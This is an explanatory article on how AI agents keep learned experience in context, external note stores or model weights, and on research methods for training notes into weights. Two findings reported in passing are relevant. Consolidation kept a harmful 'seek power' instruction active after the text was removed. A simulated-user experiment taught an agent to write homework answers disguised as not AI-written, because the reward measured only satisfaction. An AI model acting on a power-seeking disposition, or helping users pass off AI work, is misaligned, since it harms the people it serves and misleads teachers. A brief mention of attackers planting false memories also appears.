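# Where an AI agent's experience is stored: model weights, context or an external store

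## What are the three places where an agent can keep what it has learned?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model uses a tool, for example to run a command or search the web, sees the result, and continues until the task ends. While working, an agent learns things that would help it later, such as where a file is, how its user likes things done, or which repair failed last week. It can keep what it learns in three places, which are its weights, its context and an external store. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The context is the text the model can read while it produces its next output. An external store is a set of files or a database outside the model that holds text for later use.

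### Why nothing carries over by itself

A trained language model works like a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The computation uses the model's weights but does not change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a function "memory-free", meaning that anything that happened after training can affect the output only if it is part of the input. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. If a new conversation starts without those messages, the model is in the same state as it was before the first conversation.

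Agents work under the same limit. Each session with the coding agent Claude Code begins with a fresh context, and files carry over knowledge from earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's manual page *How Claude remembers your project*. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an agent that debugs a large program over a week of sessions without such files. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again, rereads the same introductory file, and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

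### An agent as a pair of weights and context

Letta, a company that builds memory software for agents, describes an agent as its weights plus its context. Two copies of one model have the same weights, but they can act as entirely different agents if they are given different instructions, documents and conversation histories. If θ stands for the weights and C for the context, the model draws its output from a probability distribution P(output | θ, C). *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) uses this formula to sort the ways of changing an agent's behavior. Further training changes θ, while prompts, search results, instruction files and notes all change C.

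The external store does not appear in the formula because it acts only through C. Even a correct note in the store has no effect on the agent unless it is loaded into the context. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a 2026 survey, describes the model's input as the current observation combined with the results of a search of the store, while θ stays unchanged. Searching a store and placing the results in the context is called retrieval.

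If an agent can still do something after the text is taken away, the ability is in its weights. An agent that keeps all its experience in files has the same weights in its thousandth session as in its first, and without the files it performs as it did at the start. For this reason Xu and colleagues compare a store to a diary, which helps only a person who consults it, and deny that it is true memory. Letta calls the same process learning in token space (tokens are the pieces of words in which a model handles text). The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that a model with fixed weights can work out a rule from text in its context and apply it to a new case, so a store's usefulness depends largely on whether the right text is in the context when the model needs it.

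### One coding agent and three things it has learned

Suppose a coding agent has worked for some weeks on an online shop's software and has learned three things. One is a fact, that the orders database has moved to a new server, and another is a preference, that its user wants short summaries of finished work. The third is a skill. Sometimes the build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program, fails with an error about a missing component. The real cause is usually that two libraries need different versions of a third, and the agent can now reliably trace which two.

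Whatever an agent learns starts out in the context, wherever it is later stored. The software adds every message, command and result to the context automatically, and the model processes the whole context each time it produces output. The software can delete something by leaving it out of the next input, and the entire context disappears when the session ends.

The context has a maximum length, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates a window of that size to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent can still fill it, because the contents of every file it opens and the output of every command it runs stay in the context. Accuracy also falls as the window fills, well before it reaches the limit. When little room remains, the software typically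 asks the model to summarize the history, then replaces the full history with the summary. The summary might keep the new database address but omit a detail of the tracing method.

An external store keeps text after the session ends. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. A model extracts key points from a dialogue as plain statements, and software saves them outside the model. When a new question comes in, the software finds the relevant statements and adds them to the context. Many systems search by meaning. They convert each note and each query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and return the notes whose lists are closest to the query's. Others match keywords or let the agent open files itself.

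Claude Code keeps what it has learned in an external store. The agent maintains an index file with one line per memory, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. The notes are in separate files, which the agent opens when it needs them. Users can read, edit or delete all of these files in a text editor. For a procedure with several steps, Anthropic recommends a skill file, a set of written instructions that the agent loads only when a task requires it.

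Reading from a store can fail in two ways. First, the search may miss the note. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the useful record is a crash log from two sessions earlier that shares almost no words with the question. Second, the note may reach the context but the model may not follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context and that strict compliance is not certain. Stores also need upkeep, since old notes go out of date and new ones contradict them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes.

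Writing to the weights requires training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, a training program gives the model a question, compares the model's answer with the right one, and shifts each weight slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this over many examples. For the moved database, Fang and colleagues' method would turn one extracted statement into several kinds of example: the same question in different wordings, a question that wrongly assumes the old address and needs correcting, and a question about something nobody recorded, which the model should decline to answer.

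Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, or it can keep those weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. That makes it feasible to train a separate adapter for each user, as Fang and colleagues did.

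An agent can use what is in its weights without a search or extra text, because the weights take part in every output. Deleting something from them is harder, because the new address isn't stored in a separate place where someone could erase it. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory methods by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), notes that removing something from a model's parameters may take further editing or retraining. Detaching an adapter is easy, but it removes everything the adapter learned, so the agent would lose the summaries and the tracing method along with the address.

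| What the agent learned | In the context | In an external store | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: the orders database has moved | The failed connection and the user's message with the new address, until the session ends | A dated note with the new address | Training on questions and answers about the database, after which the model gives the new address with no note in front of it |
| Preference: short summaries | The user's request, earlier in the conversation | A line in a file that the software loads at the start of every session | A greater probability of short summaries, whether or not anyone asks |
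| Skill: tracing the build failure | The record of a successful search, or instructions in the prompt | A skill file that lists which logs to open, in what order, and what to look for | Training on successful searches, which makes the right next step more probable at each point |

The boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) lists another form, latent memory, which keeps experience as the model's internal numerical states and so lies between text and ordinary weights.

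### The questions on which the places differ

Five questions separate the three places, and the coding agent gives each a concrete form.

Accuracy is whether the agent recalls the right address when it needs it. It also includes whether the agent says it doesn't know the address of a server nobody has mentioned, since a confident wrong address can do more damage than no address.

An agent can forget in two ways. After fifty more sessions it may no longer have the address, or learning the address may have harmed something else, such as the model's general ability to write code. Researchers call this second kind catastrophic forgetting when new training wipes out earlier knowledge or skill.

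Fang and colleagues point out that text memory requires search time and extra reading at every query, whereas memory in weights requires a training run at every write. The best place to store what an agent has learned may therefore differ between an agent that looks up the database a thousand times a day and one that needs it twice a year.

The address the agent learned needs correcting if the database moves again, the user gave the wrong address by mistake, or an attacker planted a false one. Someone then has to remove the wrong address and anything the agent derived from it.

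Oversight means that people can see what the agent has learned and trace it to the session it came from. In their survey, Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest at keeping such records and logging deletions, and memory inside the model weakest. This rating is their judgment and is not based on any single experiment.

Du proposes a similar list of design goals (usefulness, efficiency, adaptivity, faithfulness and governance) and stresses that they conflict. A system that stores everything is more likely to hold the fact it needs, but it takes more space and makes privacy harder to protect. A system that compresses heavily saves space but may drop a rare fact that matters later. The best place may also vary with what the agent has learned. A database address can become wrong overnight, while a method for tracing build failures may stay useful for years and apply to failures that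 no note describes.

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from small models with openly available weights, which outside researchers can train freely. Fang and colleagues, for example, ran their main comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, which has about nine billion weights. Researchers often don't know how far such results apply to the largest commercial models.

### Where deployed agents keep their experience in 2026

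In practice, agents store most of what they learn as text. Fang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describe the memory of production agents as almost exclusively textual. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) calls notes, wikis and skill files the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Engram has a commercial interest in that view because it trains models to use notes. But Xu and colleagues, who want more learning to go into weights, describe current practice the same way. They also think developers were right to choose external stores, which people can inspect and reverse, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to keep updating a model's weights.

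Letta also describes practical obstacles to updating a model's weights. Developers normally select training data carefully and test a model at length before releasing it, and they cannot repeat this work each time an agent learns something. If a company trains one shared model on everyone's sessions, private details may leak from one user to another. And when a better model comes out, developers can move an agent's notes to it but not the changes they made to the old model's weights.

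Regular weight updates from live use are rare, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor releases a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

Some developers combine the two approaches. Engram gave open models a fixed set of notes and trained only the weights, rewarding correct answers and low cost. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across its three test collections. The training taught the models how to use notes, and much of the benefit remained when the notes changed. After 23 million tokens of edits, a trained model still did better than an untrained one.

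## How is an agent's experience trained into its weights?

Consolidation takes what an agent has learned and stored in its context or files and trains it into the model's weights, so that the model can use it without the text. Developers usually do this in rounds. The agent works for a while with fixed weights and saves its trajectories, the full records of its tasks, and then a training program processes many of them together. A round has six steps: collect trajectories, choose which ones to train on, turn them into training examples, train the model, test the new version, and release or reject it.

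### From saved work to training examples

Saving trajectories is easy, since the software already handles every command and result. But an agent can save only what it has tried. If it has never traced a build failure to its cause, its records contain no successful example to learn from. In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fill such gaps by having a stronger model attempt the tasks the agent is bad at and saving its successful runs. (ENGRAM is a university research system, not a product of the company Engram.) In game environments, they end each saved run at the action that achieved the goal, so that the example includes that action.

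Choosing what to learn from is harder, because a program may report that a task succeeded without showing which of forty actions, or which of the notes in the context, made the difference. *OPD-Evolver* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a note's value from the tasks for which the search found it. It takes the agent's average score when it used the note and subtracts the average score when it did not, giving less weight to notes that the agent seldom used. Without this estimate, the paper's four-billion-weight model scored within a point of the same model with no memory on each of three sets of shell, security and database tasks, so nearly all the benefit of memory depended on choosing well. The estimate is imperfect because the agent decides when to use a note, and a note that it tends to pick for easy tasks will look better than it is.

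Notes that an agent has written for itself need the same care. *MDSKILL* (2026) reports that they often contain errors, repetition and contradictions, which make the notes hard to train on directly.

The form of the examples also matters. Fang and colleagues found that training on raw dialogue or extracted statements did little to help a model answer questions. Question-and-answer pairs worked if they had the same format as the later questions and the training program computed its error on the answer alone. For a skill, each step of a successful trajectory can become one example, with the goal, the current observation and the recent history as input and the recorded action as the target. Fang and colleagues also tried using a second model to generate ever harder questions, but over many sessions the questions drifted onto unrelated topics and diluted the facts they wanted to keep.

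Developers have to keep some records out of training so they can test the model on them. These should be whole trajectories, because pieces of one trajectory resemble each other closely, and testing on one piece after training on another would partly measure copying. The test has to show that the model learned the new material and lost nothing important. If the model fails, the developers need the earlier weights and the original records to fall back on.

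### Tasks without a clear score

Much real work is hard to check automatically. A program can check whether a build succeeds, but not easily whether a summary suited its reader or a redesigned checkout page was a good idea. Training on all of an agent's experience would reinforce its mistakes along with its good work. Asking users for ratings interrupts them, so researchers try to infer whether the work was good from what users write or do next.

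Such reactions are ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but does not copy it, so developers can learn little from the absence of a reaction. Some kinds of answer also draw reactions more often than others, so the reactions developers collect are a skewed sample.

The evidence that this feedback improves models is mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two large collections of real conversations, including what users complained about as well as whether they were pleased. This helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute much of the problem to how models are tested. They had models revise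 answers with and without the user's feedback, partly on artificial problems with a known solution. Revisions with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the fix depended on the feedback, other language models judging the answers often preferred the worse one. If that is right, a developer who relies on such a judge may discard good training examples and then reject a model that has improved.

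*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which reports training a small model every night on the day's user feedback, describes another problem. A user may thank the coding agent after its third failed repair, which looks like approval, and then fix the build by hand. The paper recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, skipping unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It suggests that users' actions may be more reliable evidence than their words, since a customer can give up politely without buying anything. Some of this evidence arrives late, for example when a customer returns an item or cancels a booking.

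### Three training objectives

Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest way to train on experience. Like the simple fine-tuning described earlier, it makes recorded good answers more probable. For an input x and an answer a, the training program reduces −log P(a | θ, x). Every example starts from a situation that the recorded expert reached, so if the agent makes an early mistake that the expert never made, it has no example of what to do next, and its errors can build up. Fang and colleagues saw models trained this way fall into loops of repeated text.

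In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model try the same task several times. It then raises the probability of what the model did in attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of what it did in attempts that scored below it. The model practices in situations that its own actions lead to, and it can find methods that nobody demonstrated. However, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues point out in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) that developers often have no function that can score the results. A single score for a long attempt also gives little guidance about individual steps, and if every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing.

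In on-policy self-distillation, a model trains on answers it has produced itself, which is what "on-policy" means. The method needs neither an expert's answers nor a score. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it can work without a stronger model because a model given extra information, such as a worked solution or a failed test, can sometimes judge an answer better than it could have written one unaided. The same model can therefore act as a teacher when it has that information in its context and as a student when it does not.

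| Objective | Whose answers the model trains on | What developers need | Guidance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded answers, often from a stronger model | Good recorded answers | The right next token at every position |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own | A way to score results | Usually one score |
| On-policy self-distillation | Its own | Text that makes the same model answer better | A probability for every possible next token, at every position |

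In direct comparisons, self-distillation worked better than imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it taught new skills and facts more accurately and damaged earlier abilities much less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern on programming problems, where a model that imitated the teacher's successful answers learned much less and lost more of its earlier ability. Self-distillation also achieved a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than GRPO.

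Self-distillation's lead over reinforcement learning is smaller where a reliable score exists. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on MiniHack, a dungeon game. In the simplest rooms, the agent trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, solved 100 percent and the self-distilled agent solved 98 percent. In the hardest rooms, where the agent has to find a key, the GRPO agent solved 4 percent, the self-distilled agent 10 percent, and the agent trained by imitation none. The self-distilled agent also kept a store of notes while it played, so the training objective alone may not explain the difference.

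### The self-distillation loss

Suppose the question q is where the orders database is, and the stored text M contains the new address. The student, with weights θ, receives only q and writes an answer y. The teacher is the original model, with weights θ₀ and with M in its context. It writes nothing. As *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the procedure, the training program runs the student's finished answer through both models and compares their predictions. Fang and colleagues use this loss, written here in the notation of the formula P(output | θ, C):

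L(θ) = E [ Σᵢ KL( P(· | θ₀, M, q, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ P(· | θ, q, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ) ]

E is an average over many questions and the student's answers to them. The sum Σᵢ runs over the positions in an answer, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ is the part the student has written before position i. The dot stands for every possible next token. The first probability distribution is the teacher's and the second is the student's. The two models have different weights, and only the teacher has M in its input.

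KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions p and r, it is the sum of p(v) × log(p(v)/r(v)) over all tokens v, and it is zero when the two are identical. Say the student has written "The orders database is on". Both models give those words a high probability, so they add little to the loss. At the next position, the teacher gives the new server a probability of 0.9 and the old one 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence there is about 1.15, and it falls to about 0.04 if training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2. Training therefore mostly corrects the few words that depend on the memory, and changes the model's general way of writing less.

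The order of the two distributions affects which errors are penalized most. Fang and colleagues put the teacher first, which penalizes a student most for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues put the student first, according to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). That order mainly penalizes a student for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

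The two groups also choose different teachers. Shenfeld and colleagues use a running average of the student's weights, while Fang and colleagues keep the original model. When Fang and colleagues used the previous session's student as the next teacher, errors compounded across sessions and recall of older facts eventually collapsed. This result does not rule out a running average, which changes more gradually.

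Changing the teacher can't correct errors in the memory M. If M contains a wrong address, the teacher will usually assign a higher probability to that address than to the correct one, and the student will learn it.

### ENGRAM: when can the notes be put away?

Developers might want to remove notes from an agent's store after the agent has trained on them, since a smaller store is easier to search. Yang and colleagues argue that finishing a training run isn't enough to justify removing the notes, because the model may have learned one skill but not another and would lose notes it still needs. ENGRAM therefore decides separately, for each skill, whether to train on it and whether to remove its notes from the search.

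It stores experience as a graph, with nodes for skills, tasks, experiences and environments. Links between skills show which one the agent needs before it can learn another. Each record contains the skill it belongs to, the conditions under which it applies, the actions, the result and the source.

A first gate decides which skills enter training. A skill can enter if the agent already performs it well enough, has enough records of it, and has either never trained on it or improved at it since last training on it. A skill can also enter if the graph holds at least two successful records of it from the stronger model, even if the agent has never succeeded at it. When skills could not enter through these demonstrations, success on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, fell from 90.3 to 85.8 percent.

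The model is trained by plain imitation with an adapter, and the main experiments use Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. The notes remain in the prompt during training, so the model might succeed only when it has them. The second gate checks for this by comparing the new model's score without retrieval (A_new) to the old model's score with retrieval (A_old) on records kept out of training. A skill passes if A_new − A_old is at least a chosen margin, which may be slightly negative, and A_new is above a fixed minimum. The minimum is needed because a new model could perform poorly and still beat a very bad old one. The skill must also have contributed at least one valid training example.

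When a skill passes, the agent uses the new adapter for it without searching the store, and the software moves most of the skill's records to an archive that the agent does not search. When a skill fails, its notes remain searchable. The agent may still use the new adapter with those notes if a further test shows that this works better than the old model with the notes.

Yang and colleagues tested the second gate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts. The store held 600 records covering five skills, three of which passed. Parsing complex questions failed because the old model with notes did better than the new one. Handling several answers failed because the new model did better but was still below the minimum. The software archived 331 records and left 269. On new questions, it scored 70.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 71.1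 when all records were still searchable. Archiving the same number of records at random gave 67.6, and archiving the records of every trained skill without a test left 13 records and gave 66.8.

These figures support testing before removal, but 584 of the 600 records came from the benchmark's own training answers, not an agent's work. The gate can also rely on very little evidence, as in a shopping test where one skill's records were removed from the external store after the new model matched three recorded actions. In tasks with many steps, matching a recorded action is only a rough sign of success, since several actions may be right and one wrong action changes everything after it.

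Across six benchmarks, the full system scored 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the same graph with fixed weights. The trained model without notes also beat the untrained model with notes on all six, and the trained model with notes did best. The system's lead over other published methods, which Yang and colleagues ran themselves, was sometimes small. On ALFWorld, the best rival, SkillRL, reached 89.9 percent, and the gap between the two was well within the variation between runs. These experiments used a single round of training, so it is unclear how the system would perform after many rounds.

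### Cortex: how much of the benefit survives without the text?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, define consolidation by its result. They begin with a text that clearly improves a model's performance, train the model, take the text away and measure what is left. The consolidation rate is the share of the improvement that remains:

consolidation rate = (trained model without text − original without text) / (original with text − original without text)

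The consolidation rate is the share of the improvement from a text that remains after training, when the model no longer has the text. For example, a summary of past experience raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B on a customer-service test from 60.3 to 64.7 percent. After training, one version of Cortex reached 62.0 percent without the summary, a consolidation rate of just under 39 percent. If the text doesn't help in the first place, the rate has no meaning, and the problem may be ability rather than memory. The retention rate is the trained model's score on things that should not have changed, divided by the original model's score on them.

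Their tests cover five families of tasks:

- Agent experience: summaries of lessons from household tasks and customer service.
- New programming interfaces: documents for 15 recently released Python packages, with 150 problems that a program can check.
- Persona: instructions to behave in a certain way, such as seeking power.
- Suppression: instructions to refuse questions about ten particular people or things.
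- Changed facts: 50 facts, with questions that restate each one or require a further inference from it.

Cortex has the model, acting as teacher, write questions that the text would help answer and then answer them with the text in its context. For agent tasks it uses successful trajectories instead. A student without the text then learns to match the teacher's probabilities and its internal states at each layer. The student trains on fixed answers written by the teacher, unlike in on-policy self-distillation. Training changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research connects with stored facts. One version makes low-rank changes to existing weights, as LoRA does, and the other adds a few new channels to each layer.

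Zhang, He and colleagues compared Cortex with several other approaches. OPCD is an on-policy method with a loss close to the one described above. Doc2LoRA and SHINE use a separate network that converts a text directly into an adapter. AlphaEdit changes single facts in selected layers.

| Task and model | Method | Consolidation rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 interfaces at once, Qwen2.5-14B | Cortex | 66–74% | 98–99% |
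| | OPCD | 41% | about 100% |
| Household tasks, GPT-OSS-20B | Cortex, new channels | 97% | 95% |
| | Cortex, low-rank | 101% | 23% |
| One changed fact, Qwen3-Instruct | Cortex | 84–89% | 103–110% |
| | Doc2LoRA | 95% | 86% |
| 50 changed facts in sequence, Qwen2.5-14B | Cortex, new channels | 88.9% | 99.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 22.7% | 96.0% |
| Suppression, GPT-OSS-20B | Cortex | 97–100% | 76–83% |
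| Suppression, two other models | SHINE | 100–103% | 4–10% |

A method can have a high consolidation rate and still seriously damage a model's other abilities. The low-rank version of Cortex learned the household tasks completely but kept less than a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's score on general knowledge and mathematics. Suppression lowered every model's scores on questions about neighboring subjects by 9 to 20 points out of 100, though scores on a broad test of reasoning fell by at most 3.3. Conversely, two methods that adjust weights during use kept nearly all of two Qwen models' earlier ability on the programming tasks but recovered at most 11 percent of the benefit.

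Cortex did better than OPCD despite training on fixed answers, which complicates the case for training on the student's own answers. But the two methods differ in other ways. When the researchers trained an ordinary adapter on Cortex's data to match the teacher's probabilities, its consolidation rate on the interface task was 23 points lower than that of Cortex with new channels. Which weights are trained and whether internal states are matched therefore appear to matter as well. In GPT-OSS-120B, matching the teacher's probabilities recovered 16.6 points more than imitating its answers.

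After consolidating the 50 changed facts, the version with new channels answered 95 percent of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but only 49 percent of questions that required a further inference from them. On the customer-service test, the low-rank version fell to 56.3 percent, below the untrained model. In two models, the method also preserved about 95 to 100 percent of the effect of a harmful instruction to seek power after the instruction was removed.

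The researchers wrote the texts by hand and adapted them to each model where necessary, so that each text was useful from the start. Cortex therefore tests the later steps of consolidation under favorable conditions. A deployed agent would first have to find and verify its own lessons.

### Learning from users' replies

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to extract those lessons while people use the agent. Their server runs the model, collects its conversations and trains it in the background. The training uses whatever follows an action, such as a user's reply or an error message, as evidence about that action.

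A second model, the judge, reads each action together with what followed. It votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or unclear, and the majority becomes a score for reinforcement learning. The judge also looks for corrections, such as a user writing "you should have checked the file first," and turns them into short hints. The training program adds the hint to the original request and computes the probability that the agent's model now assigns to each word of its earlier answer. The model is then trained to match these probabilities without the hint. Most replies contain no usable correction, so the system combines the hints with the more frequent scores.

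A poor hint can push the teacher's probabilities so far from the student's that training becomes unstable. The program therefore generates several hints and picks the one for which the teacher's likely next tokens best match the student's. It also limits how much any one token can change the model.

In the main experiment, a larger language model played three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The agent was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has about four billion weights, and it trained after every 16 examples. The researchers counted the sessions it took for the agent's first reply, given before the user had stated any preference, to satisfy the user three times in a row. They compared this training against Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store memories outside the model.

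| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints worked much better together than alone. For a single user, though, training was no faster than storing notes, and its advantage appeared only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others.

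The preferences were simple enough for a program to check. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of feedback, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The simulated student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, and the agent learned to provide them. The training signal measured whether the user was satisfied, not whether the request was a good one. Real users state their wishes less consistently than a model playing a role, and sometimes say thank you when they have given up.

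## Are there forms of memory between a training run and a prompt?

Researchers have built several forms of memory between a training run and a prompt. Some change a few of the model's weights while it reads. Others use a second network to generate an adapter in seconds, and still others replace stored text with trained lists of numbers.

These methods build on the way a language model handles its context. For every token the model reads, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value holds what the token contributes to later text. To produce the next token, the model compares a query with all the earlier keys and mixes the values whose keys match best. The software saves the keys and values in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The cache grows with every token, and *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu,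 Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 84 gigabytes for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training stores what the model reads in a fixed number of weights, so this memory does not grow with the text. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small memory network M to a language model. For each token, with key k and value v, the software measures the error ‖M(k) − v‖² and changes M's weights to reduce it. The change follows the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as the weights change. A token that fits what M already holds has a small gradient and changes little. An unexpected token changes more, so Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise". The full rule for token t is:

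Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, and θₜ is the step size that scales it (not the model's weights). The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries over some surprise from earlier tokens. If the coding agent reads that the orders database has moved, this can help M store the new address when it appears a few words later. The gate αₜ controls forgetting, from 0 (keep everything) to 1 (clear the memory).

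Behrouz and colleagues hid a piece of information in 16,000 tokens of other text. Across three variants of this test, the main version of Titans found it 95.2 to 98.4 percent of the time. Mamba2, another design that compresses text into a fixed-size state, found it 0 to 5.4 percent of the time. The paper's language models were small, with 170 to 760 million weights. Developers have to train a Titans model with its memory network from the start.

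Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) independently rebuilt the design in *Titans Revisited*, because its code was not public, and got less favorable results. Adding the memory network raised their model's score for ranking film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.43, but a standard recommender reached 0.45. They then froze everything except the memory and trained it for 50 passes over news articles. Accuracy barely changed, and later it slowly fell. This suggests that a memory network may not learn much by itself once the rest of the model is fixed. The result does not contradict the findings on long texts, because their inputs had at most 512 tokens.

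Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid building a new model. Each feed-forward layer already ends by multiplying a list of numbers z by a matrix W, and they use W as the memory. The model reads a chunk of text with the current W, and the software then updates W before the next chunk. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. For a single token, the update is:

W ← W + ηvzᵀ

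The target v represents the tokens that come next. If the model later computes a similar list z′, the layer's output changes from Wz′ to Wz′ + η(z · z′)v. The more alike z and z′ are, the further the output shifts toward what followed last time. After the agent has once read "the orders database is on" followed by the new server's name, the same words would make that name more probable. Many earlier methods used the current token as the target, which stores the text but helps less with predicting what follows.

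Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base the same further training, about 35 billion tokens, but let only one copy update W while reading. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the copy that updated W scored 78.7 percent at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3 percent for the other copy, and 77.0 percent compared with 74.8 percent at 128,000 tokens. It scored half a point lower than the other copy at 4,000 tokens.

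At the end of each document, the software resets W to its original values so that information from one text doesn't carry over to the next. An agent using the method this way would lose the address when the session ended. A developer could save the changed matrices instead, but these experiments measure only how well the model uses a text it is still reading.

Other versions vary what the weights learn or when they change. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) continues ordinary next-token training on the text the model is given, after an earlier stage has prepared the starting weights to benefit from it. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the question the model has to answer.

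### Moving knowledge from fast weights to slow ones

The method in Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues' *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) is meant to make such changes last. It uses a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The fast block adapts quickly, but each update can overwrite what it learned before. The model therefore stops taking input before the update, and a procedure called knowledge seeding transfers the fast block's knowledge to the slower block:

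1. The software computes the fast block's update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of low-rank weights, called an expert, to the slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student is the model with the update and the new expert. Training changes only the expert, until the student's predictions are close to the teacher's.
4. The software applies the update and clears any experts that earlier rounds added to the fast block, which frees them for new material.

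The student trains partly on its own answers, as in the self-distillation described earlier. It also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher did. The teacher's advantage here is the old state of the fast block rather than a document in its context. The slower block's existing weights stay fixed, so the new knowledge cannot overwrite them.

In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about a passage in its context, with a randomly chosen expert switched on to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each of the most promising texts and rewards the model for those that improve the copy's score. (Anthropic also uses the name "dreaming", but for a process that organizes an agent's stored memories.)

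Behrouz and colleagues tested both phases by asking the model questions about a passage it could no longer see. The original model answered 31.9 percent correctly, and the full method raised this to 48.9 percent. SEAL, the earlier method that dreaming builds on, reached 46.7 percent. Without dreaming the score was 35.7 percent, so most of the gain came from the practice texts. Using four levels of memory instead of two added less than a point. Seeding alone did better on reasoning, raising Qwen3-8B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8 to 79.2 percent. A form of self-distillation reached 76.6 percent. The method solved 80 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 72.5 percent for SEAL, but that test had only eight tasks.

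### A second network that writes an adapter

Sleep requires training steps each time the model stores something. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, is trained in advance and then needs only one pass over each new text. The Cortex comparison included a hypernetwork for documents, Doc2LoRA, from *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026). *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) extends the released Doc2LoRA network to a series of sessions, in a system called CLAM (Carried Latent Adapter Memory).

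The base model, whose weights stay fixed, first processes a session. The hypernetwork compresses the model's internal states into a fixed number of slots and merges them with the slots from earlier sessions:

new slot = (1 − g) × old slot + g × content from the latest session

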